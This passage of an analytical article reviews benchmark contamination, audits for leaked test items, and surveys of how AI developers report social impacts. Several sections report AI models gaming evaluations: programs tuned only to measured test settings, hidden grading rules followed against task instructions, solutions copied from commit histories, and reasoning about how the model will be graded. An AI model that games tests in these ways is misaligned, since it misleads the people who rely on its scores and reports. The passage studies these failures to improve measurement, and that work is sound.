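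These gaps are small. The mathematics test has about 1,300 problems, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the repeated pattern is better evidence than any single gap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that post-training could also have the opposite effect. When models had seen more than ten copies of the MATH test, post-training on MATH's training problems made them worse at predicting the test's solutions, apparently because it overwrote what they had memorized.

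Later training is therefore most likely to remove the effect of contamination if there were few copies of the test, they appeared early, and plenty of fresh text followed. It does so less reliably if post-training uses the same kind of task. When the leak happens during post-training, as in LeakScale, there may be little later training to remove its effect.

### Programs fitted to a test that had not leaked

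Even without contamination, a score can also stop measuring what people think it measures. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up programs for graphics chips. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and software measured its speed on a few known settings, such as particular problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Gallego then tested the final version on a setting not used in the selection.

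The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting version on the known settings. For 16 of them (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new setting. Nine of the 16 were tuned to the particular settings in the test, although nobody had told the models to cheat. Opus, for example, wrote a fast route for calculations of degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow route for everything else. Its program ran about eight times as fast as the original on the test but 10% slower on a calculation of degree 3. Two other programs gave wrong results on the new setting. One of them was 36 times as fast on the test but had a slightly wrong constant in code that the test never ran.

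Three of the remaining failures relied on statistical features of the test data, and the other two were harmless because the hardware left no room for a speedup on the new setting. Without those two, the rate is 26%. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once on a single type of chip, so even the 30% could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. A language model sorted the failures into types, and a second pass gave the same type in 15 of 21 cases.

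Three task descriptions also accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final test. None of the 16 failures came from those tasks, and the leak made some programs look better than they were. With the setting disclosed, GPT-5.5 wrote a program for one of these tasks that ran 2.3 times as fast as the original on the final test. In a new run without the disclosure, its program was a third slower than the original.

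Gallego also shows mathematically why repeated selection wears out a test. Suppose the search receives *k* yes-or-no answers about which program scored better on *N* randomly drawn settings. With probability 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true one by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where *B* is the range of possible scores. After ten such answers, guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of its range with 95% confidence would take about 530 settings. The tasks had only about three each, and the models received detailed timings as well.

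This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the neglect that critics describe. Selection rewarded speed in the measured settings, and some programs became slower or incorrect in unmeasured ones. But 70% of the improvements carried over, some to very different settings. In the terms of Haupt and colleagues' model, work on a measured item usually helped the unmeasured one and sometimes harmed it. The unmeasured item here was a program's speed in another setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether bias or privacy would respond the same way.

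### What undisclosed training data leave unknown

These experiments show that exposure to a test can raise a model's score. They can't be used to determine how much of a particular company's score comes from exposure, because outsiders rarely know how many copies of the test were in the training data, when they appeared during training, or what training followed. Audits of released models can find signs of a leak, but the same leak could add nothing to one model's score and many points to another's.

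Even a complete list of leaked questions would not be enough to correct the score. Suppose a test has 70 ordinary questions and 30 hard ones, and without any leak a model would answer 49 of the ordinary ones and 3 of the hard ones correctly, for a true score of 52%. If the hard questions leak and the model memorizes all of them, it scores 79%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 70%, which is still 18 points too high because only the ordinary questions remain.

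Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items deliberately, at known rates. The developer can then learn what memorization looks like in its own model and estimate the clean score as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\big]$$

For each question, *p* is the estimated probability that it leaked, *q* is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak, and *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. In simulations, the score estimated from these values was often closer to the true score than the score obtained by dropping suspect items, especially when memorization was strong. About ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the estimate of *p*, but *q* needed many more. Detection was nearly perfect for questions with 64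 or more copies and barely better than chance for those with one. The method also requires the developer's cooperation, since nobody else can insert items into the training data.

None of these experiments used a test of bias or other social harm, but published tests of that kind could leak into training data in the same way.

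## Audits of released models for leaked test items

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which test items a model would see. Auditors of a released model have to infer from its behaviour which test items were in its training data. They have six main methods, each with a typical way of failing.

| Method | What the auditor does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches the training data for passages that match test items | Misses reworded or translated items, and flags passages that are simply common |
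| Completion | Gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it writes the rest | A capable model may guess the rest |
| Low loss | Checks whether the model finds the test's wording unusually easy to predict | Plain or formulaic text is easy to predict anyway |
| Fresh replica | Writes new items like the old ones and compares the scores | The new items may be harder |
| Altered tasks | Changes the requirements of a well-known task | The change may make the task harder |
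| Unprompted reproduction | Lets the model keep writing after its answer and looks for other test items | Misses items that the model remembers but does not recite |

### Overlap and replicas

Checking for text overlap requires access to the training data, so developers have mostly searched their own. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that OpenAI's researchers flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks when they evaluated GPT-3 in 2020. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers reported significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The controlled experiments showed that such counts can't be converted into the number of points contamination adds to a model's score.

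Auditors can test a model without access to its training data by using new problems that imitate a public benchmark. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues produced GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, with Mistral's models among those affected. No model could have memorized these problems, so the result is good evidence that some GSM8K scores were too high. But the drop doesn't show whether a model was trained on GSM8K's own items or only on similar ones. The new problems might also be harder. Comparing several models helps to check this, because harder problems should lower every model's score.

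### Why membership inference falls short of proof

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. To prove that it did, an auditor would need to know how often models that never saw the text behave the same way. For a released model, this would mean training a second copy on everything except that text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Auditors usually compare the model's behaviour on the suspect text with its behaviour on text written after its training ended. But newer text can also differ in subject and style, and the method may be detecting that difference.

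Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, accept that an audit based only on a model's replies cannot prove that particular data were used in training. Their November 2026 study shows how far such a black-box audit can get. The auditor stops at a chosen point in a document and asks the model for the next token. The auditor then asks again, this time putting extracts from three similar documents in front of the text. If the model has not seen the document, the extracts tend to help. If it has memorized the document, they tend to interfere. The contamination score is the share of changed answers that got worse:

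$$S = \frac{\text{right answers that became wrong}}{\text{all answers that changed between right and wrong}}$$

In one example, the small open model Pythia-410M processed a patent text from its training data. The extracts helped at 2 points and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85 (11/13). On a patent from 2025, they helped at 10 points and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09 (1/11).

Only about one point in ten changes, so choosing points at random wastes most of the requests. Lau and colleagues instead choose words that occur in both the document and the extracts, which cuts the number of requests to about a third. An audit of 100 documents, with 16 points in each and two requests per point, takes at most 3,200 requests.

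Tests of the method covered 11 open models with known training data. When a collection of texts the model had seen was compared with one it had not, the seen collection scored higher about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same comparison was correct 59% of the time with a simple low-loss test, 60% with a version based on the least predictable tokens, and 73% with a check of whether the model could continue a passage word for word. The unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in style may have contributed to the 95%.

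The method did much worse on five commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of the points. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts they had very probably seen scored close to texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models, although it has been public since 2020. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong models already predict familiar text so well that few answers can change. A low score for a leading commercial model is therefore not evidence that its training data contained no test items.

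### Models that write out the next question

A model gives much stronger evidence of leakage when it recites a long test item without being given the text. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such recitation of items from 20 benchmarks in four public base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. "Benchleaking" is their word for contamination.

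Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and cut off the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing up to a fixed length, and some went on to write other questions from the same test. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ERNIE wrote 15 more in the order of the test file, and 14 matched the originals completely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a misspelling in the original, "examble".

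An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer as part of the same item. Differences in capitalization and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase did not count. For most programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked equally well did not count. Qin and colleagues also did not count the question they had asked or the solved examples.

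| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
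| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

A model that can produce dozens of complete items in the right order very probably had the test file, or a copy of it, in its training data. The developer may have included it by accident, since these benchmarks have been public for years and are easy to collect along with other web text that isn't carefully filtered.

Even exact matches can be misleading. WinoGrande consists largely of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one twin can often write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but Qin and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of exposure.

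The strict rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but may have different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of the items met the strict rule. ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU may be low partly because of the length limit. The models could write only 256 tokens there, too few to recite many further questions, compared with 4,096 on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions.

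### What happens to the ranking

Qin and colleagues estimated how much the scores depended on leaks by computing an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong while still counting it in the total. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. MiMo lost 5 points, mostly on HumanEval, where its score dropped from 98.78% to 25.76%.

Recomputing scores with leaked items counted as wrong can badly understate a model's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. With 96.3% of HumanEval counted as wrong, the highest possible score is 3.7%. ERNIE scored 3.66%, which means it solved all six problems that had not leaked. On OpenBookQA, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions that had not leaked.

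The ranking is very different if leaked items are dropped instead of marked wrong. Dividing each Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak, and averaging over the 20 benchmarks, gives about 84 for ERNIE, 80 for MiMo and Hy3, and 78 for DeepSeek, so ERNIE is still first. This method has the bias described earlier, since the remaining items may not be typical, and they may also include leaks that the audit missed. The audit shows that many of the answers had leaked to ERNIE, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

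The published figures suggest that the leak inflated ERNIE's score on GPQA-Main somewhat. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others, and the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, the leak raised ERNIE's overall score by about 9 points, to 59%. The gap is smaller on GSM8K, where ERNIE solved 92% of the leaked problems and about 87% of the others.

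DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, and over a third of each loss comes from the WinoGrande matches that Qin and colleagues discount. Both models score close to 80 with little detectable leakage, so high scores on these tests don't require leaked items. ERNIE's result matters beyond the ranking because researchers use open base models to compare training methods. A method that brings out memorized answers could appear to improve reasoning.

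### Altered tasks and rules nobody stated

Test items can also leak into a model during post-training, when developers train it to carry out long tasks. The model may then have learned a task's solution or hidden grading rules even if it never recites the task. Qin and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of this problem.

The first was MaxxBench, in which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase file names. When the test was repeated, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68%. These drops are consistent with heavy training on the original tasks, but they would also appear if the altered tasks were harder for all models. A model known to have had no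 exposure to DeepSWE would be a useful comparison.

The second study, by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, examined Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line and grades them with hidden tests. They found that in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts, its output included rules from the hidden tests as though the instructions had contained them, which never happened with the earlier Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still followed the original rule.

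Qin and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Kimi K3.1 Pro output apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and supplied the first words of the models' reasoning, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact note range that the hidden test allowed for each voice, although the task description didn't include any ranges.

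Another language model counted the cases, and some of the rules may have been guesses. Vocal ranges, for instance, are standard in harmony textbooks. Kimi K3's six cases give a rough idea of how often guessing or misjudgement occurs, and 34 is far above that. It is harder to explain as a guess when a model keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts, so that behaviour is the stronger evidence of the two.

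### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for a year and a half. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with help from software engineers. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

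One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that weren't in the report, such as a function name, and others checked for features that weren't requested. If all the flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer could score only about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

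The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when the project had introduced it. The model could have learned this from the project's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. When a benchmark is made from public code, it is hard to tell whether a model has seen the benchmark or only the project, since the project's history contains the answers.

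OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the text. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini wrote out the description and the fix, including the line numbers. The published example from GPT-5.2 is less convincing, because the model received a hint describing what its two-line fix had to do. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't give the number of leaked tasks or the effect on any model's score. The evidence is therefore enough to distrust small differences near the top of the ranking, but too limited to correct them.

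OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of leakage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Copying an answer found during the test inflates a score as a leak does, but searching the training data would not reveal it.

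### Advertised and unadvertised benchmarks

If developers widely inflated the scores they publish, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on those they don't. Ho and colleagues tested this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others.

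On average, the models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. The leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress. Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could explain it by repeatedly splitting the benchmarks into two random groups. Random splits produced a gap at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark set the scale, so the result is not statistically significant.

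This is useful evidence against the idea that benchmark progress is mostly an illusion, because even a gap of 0.12 is small compared with several years of improvement, but it doesn't show that gaming is absent or harmless. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and 0.12 is nearly the whole estimated gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The average covers all developers, so it could hide one that gamed heavily. The sorting is crude because a single published score puts a benchmark in the advertised group for all developers, and a developer can tune a model for a benchmark without advertising the result. The comparison dates from 2025, so it can't show whether leakage has increased since, as Qin and colleagues argue.

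Epoch AI has since noted some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, these models may be further behind closed ones than their scores indicate. Audits could also give a lopsided picture. The four models in the Benchleaking study are all publicly available base models, and outsiders can't run the same test on the leading closed models because their makers don't release the base versions.

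### What leaks have to do with societal neglect

Contaminated scores can mislead people choosing a model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. He also found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported scores in their launch announcements and mentioned signs of memorization in the footnotes. A buyer who sees only the headline score may give a model work it can't do, which could also harm the people who depend on that work.

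OpenAI uses capability results in decisions about releasing models and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. A leak in a test of dangerous abilities would usually exaggerate those abilities and make regulators too cautious, while a leak in a test of bias or harmful advice would make a model look safer than it is. The second mistake would be more serious for the public, but none of the 20 benchmarks in the Benchleaking study tests for bias, privacy leaks or harmful advice.

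Removing leaked items from capability tests would do little about the neglect of societal impact. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models kept nearly all of their points, but those points don't measure bias or energy use. Leakage, like the gaming of Arena, is also poor evidence that competition on scores takes effort away from societal impact, since leaving test items in the training data takes no work.

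## What developers publish about social impact, and the reasons they give

The documents developers publish with their models are more direct evidence of how much they consider social impact than leaked test items or gamed rankings, which reveal little about it. A reader can check these documents to see whether a company reported a test for bias or an estimate of its electricity use. Reuel and colleagues carried out the first large survey of such documents and interviewed ten people about why so much was missing from them.

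### How the survey scored each report

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected the system cards, technical reports and other material that 54 developers had issued with 186 model releases. They added 248 sources that appeared after a model's release. Third parties produced 211 of these. Developers produced the other 37, reporting only on their own models in 17 and testing their own models alongside those of other companies in 20.

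Annotators gave each release report a score from 0 to 3 on each of the seven dimensions of social impact. The table gives invented examples for bias.

| Score | What the report contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific about the dimension | The report never mentions bias |
| 1 | A vague statement | "We check our models for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 91% on BBQ", a test of social bias |
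| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the prompts, the scoring rule and the test's limitations |

The scoring rules were looser for environmental impact and financial cost. A report that named only the type of chip and the length of training received a score of 1, because a reader could use these to estimate both.

Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research did the scoring. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, agreeing exactly on 85% and differing by more than one point on 4%. The scores therefore seem consistent, but they measure only how much a report discloses, so a full account of a badly designed bias test would still earn a 3.

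### Two averages that measure different things

The survey's best-known result is that first-party release reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The first figure seems inconsistent with the averages by sector, which were 0.77 for release reports from academic developers, 0.56 for those from companies and non-profits, and 0.36 for those from government bodies. The average for all release reports can't be as high as 0.77 if only the academic reports averaged that much and the rest averaged less.

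The 186 release reports have an average score of 0.56 when each quarter is weighted by its number of models. The higher figure of 0.77 appears to include results that developers published later. These tend to be fuller and, judging by the survey's totals, scored about 2 on average. For example, fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after OpenAI released the model. Many customers had already chosen it by then, so 0.56 is the better guide to what people could read when a model came out.

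Comparing either figure with 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders, because 2.64 describes how thoroughly outsiders report on what they choose to evaluate. A release report that never mentions privacy gets a zero for privacy, but an outside study of bias that never mentions it isn't scored on privacy. Reuel and colleagues also searched for outside studies using terms such as "bias", "toxic" and "carbon", and kept only peer-reviewed papers.

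A fairer comparison counts only the cases where developers reported something. Across 186 reports and seven dimensions, they could have done so 1,302 times and did so 429 times, with an average score of about 1.7. A little over half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64 therefore comes from developers reporting nothing on a dimension, and the rest from thinner reporting when they did address it.

### What developers and outsiders cover

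| Dimension | Release reports with any information | Average score of release reports | Third-party results | First-party coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.92 | 1,388 | −3.93 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.54 | 164 | −2.22 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.66 | 154 | −2.92 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.72 | 386 | −4.66 |
| Bias | 33% | 0.70 | 465 | −3.64 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 162 | −4.55 |
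| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.12 | 0 | −0.03 |

The last column comes from a regression, which Reuel and colleagues used to check whether the gap persisted after they allowed for other differences. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}\geq k)}{P(\text{score}<k)} = \beta F + z - c_k$$

*F* is 1 for a first-party report and 0 for a third-party one, and β is the coefficient in the table. The threshold *c* sets how hard it is to reach score *k*. The term *z* covers the developer, its country and region, the type of organization, the year, and whether the model's parameters can be downloaded.

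For bias, β means that a first-party report's odds of reaching any given score are about 0.026 times those of an otherwise similar outside study. If the outside study had an 80% chance of scoring 3, the first-party report would have a chance of about 10%. The coefficients are clearly negative for six dimensions. Reuel and colleagues write that the gap persists across all seven, but they found no third-party results on labour, so the data cannot support a comparison there. The regression also counts missing topics as zeros, so its coefficients reflect both the topics that reports omit and the topics they cover in little detail.

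Third parties do a good deal of evaluation on bias and sensitive content, which partly contradicts the critics' premise that nobody makes up for what developers neglect. But about half of all third-party results concern sensitive content alone, and the evaluators concentrate on well-known models, mainly from the United States and then from China. The survey includes 101 third-party results on sensitive content in Anthropic's models and none on the models' environmental impact.

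### Differences between developers

Among the large companies, Google had the highest average at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74, Anthropic 0.51, Alibaba 0.33 and Mistral 0.32. At least ten developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero on every dimension.

A company could report thoroughly on one subject and not at all on another. Meta averaged 2.75 for environmental cost over eight models, while Anthropic's nine models and Mistral's eleven all scored zero. Anthropic averaged 1.33 on sensitive content. Meta's record is strong evidence that a large developer can report environmental costs at release.

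The type of organization made less difference than one might expect. Academic and non-profit developers had about four times companies' odds of reaching a given score on environmental cost. But companies scored higher on bias, averaging 0.76, compared with 0.50 for non-profits and 0.38 for academic developers. Only eight releases came from academic developers and 12 from non-profits, so a few projects could account for these differences. An interviewee at a start-up suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have less money.

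### A long decline and one better quarter

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on environmental cost and bias. Combining their quarterly figures gives the following averages.

| Period of release | Models | All seven dimensions | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 27 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
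| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, the last quarter covered, reaching its highest level since early 2024. Scores for bias and sensitive content were the best since early 2023, and the privacy score rose from zero to 0.64. The score for environmental cost kept falling, and no report that quarter mentioned labour conditions. The quarter covered only 11 models, so one thorough report could raise the average for a dimension by 0.27, and a single quarter isn't enough to establish a recovery.

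A changing mix of developers could also explain part of the decline. The early years include research projects that published a lot about their methods, while many later releases came from companies that publish very little. Following the same company over time avoids this problem. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

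The paper dates the sharp fall in environmental reporting to the period after the third quarter of 2023, but the averages fell most between 2022 and 2023. Some of the decline may have little to do with the environment. Naming the chips and training time was enough to score a 1, so a company that stopped disclosing its computing power for competitive reasons would also lose points for environmental reporting.

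### Two other measures of disclosure

Stanford researchers publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models and with what effects.

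The averages behind the 18-point fall cover different indicators and different companies. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and they also scored several new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team compiled reports for the other six, including these three. Tougher indicators and less cooperative companies could both lower the average even if no company became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which the addition of new companies cannot explain, although the new indicators may have contributed.

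The index measures openness in general, not social impact specifically, but both it and the survey show that developers say little about computing power or about what happens once people are using a model.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) examines whether developers reported results for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Three of the five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

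This contrast has more to do with developers' use of shared tests than with their attention to society. Stanford HAI points out that the leading laboratories do run their own safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that allows comparison. The responsible AI benchmarks are also poorly suited to measuring social impact. BBQ measures bias, but several others measure help with cyberattacks or resistance to harmful requests. None of the nine measures energy use or labour conditions, so a developer could report them all and still leave out most of the seven dimensions.

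Stanford HAI says one reason fairness lacks a standard score is that a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical diagnosis tool. It also cites studies in which training that improved one desirable property, such as privacy, worsened another, such as fairness. A low score on one property may therefore result from training to improve another rather than from work on capability.

The same report counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The count depends on media coverage, and wider use of AI would produce more incidents even if evaluation had stayed the same, so the rise alone doesn't show that poor evaluation caused it.

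### Subjects in late-2026 documents

By late 2026, leading companies were publishing long safety documents with their models, though much of their content fell outside the seven dimensions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for Anthropic's November models, focusing on what is new. The card begins with a summary of training. Section 2 covers evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for catastrophic risks) and includes biological threats and a report by METR. Section 3 covers cyberattacks, section 4 safeguards and harmlessness, and section 5 the safety of models that act on their own. The card also assesses the model's own welfare.

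The documents aimed at a wider audience present capability first. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models opens with advances in coding, knowledge work and science, then covers restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has headings for performance, coding, cybersecurity, science and engineering, safety and alignment, and data privacy, but none for bias, environmental impact or labour.

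OpenAI's documents from the same period also address harmful requests and whether models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that it applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. These results fall mostly under the dimension of sensitive content. Changes made six days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern alignment, including cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade it.

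| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Opens the September card's summary and leads the November announcement | Not the subject of the safety overview |
| Catastrophic risk | Two numbered sections of the November card, on scaling-policy evaluations and cyberattacks | Violent attack planning appears among the harmful requests |
| Seven social dimensions | A section on safeguards and harmlessness, and a heading on data privacy in the announcement | Harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and limits for minors |

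Headings are a crude guide to emphasis, because a section on safeguards can contain a detailed bias test and a long section can contain little information.

Attention to catastrophic risk may be one cause of neglect that has little to do with leaderboards. If a company has a limited number of safety evaluators, time spent testing for weapons and cyberattack risks may leave less time to test for bias or privacy problems. Neither company's documents show how it divides its evaluators' time, so this is a guess.

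### What ten interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Only seven worked for companies or non-profits, while two were at universities and one was at a civil society organization, although the paper describes the interviewees as representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers. Seven of the ten were in the United States.

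A model designer at an American company said that evaluations are often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another employee, who works on evaluation, said that companies want to meet regulations and understand their risks well enough to decide which to accept.

Concern for reputation seems to encourage companies to report some social impacts and discourage them from reporting others. According to one of the university researchers, companies test for toxicity more than for bias or unequal performance because offensive output can embarrass them. This fits the survey, where developers reported on sensitive content more often than on any other dimension. But an interviewee at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

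Politics had a similar effect on how the American model designer's company treats bias. The designer said the company gives bias reasonable consideration but does not make it a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The designer was describing both how much work the company does on bias and how much it is willing to say about that work.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of methods and staff. One said that designing a new evaluation framework takes a lot of time, and another said that non-profits lack research staff. Someone who wants to estimate emissions may be unable to, because emissions depend on where the data centres are, and some compute providers won't reveal this.

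Reuel and colleagues attribute the scarcity of reports on privacy and labour largely to a lack of reliable methods. This can only partly explain the scarcity for privacy, since outsiders produced 162 results on it and Google averaged 1.27. For labour, a developer may not need a sophisticated test to report what it or its contractors pay workers and which countries those workers live in. One interviewee called labour conditions a matter "of the highest importance" that people usually overlook.

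A survey of business leaders reported in the AI Index gives some support to the explanation about resources. When asked about obstacles to responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge, 48% budgets and 41% uncertainty about regulation. However, the survey covers many industries, and most of the organizations in it probably use AI without developing large models.

The ten interviewees are too few and too similar to represent the industry. Reuel and colleagues found them through professional contacts and referrals, and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. The interviewees may also have given reasons that sounded respectable. Still, people rarely volunteer that their company plays down bias for political reasons, so that claim is more believable.

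### Do leaderboards explain the gaps?

None of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures sensitive content, privacy or labour conditions, yet half of the release reports in the survey covered sensitive content, 17% covered privacy and 8% covered labour. Omission from leaderboards is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for neglect, because it should lead developers to neglect all three about equally. The risk of embarrassment, the availability of established methods and legal duties explain these differences better.

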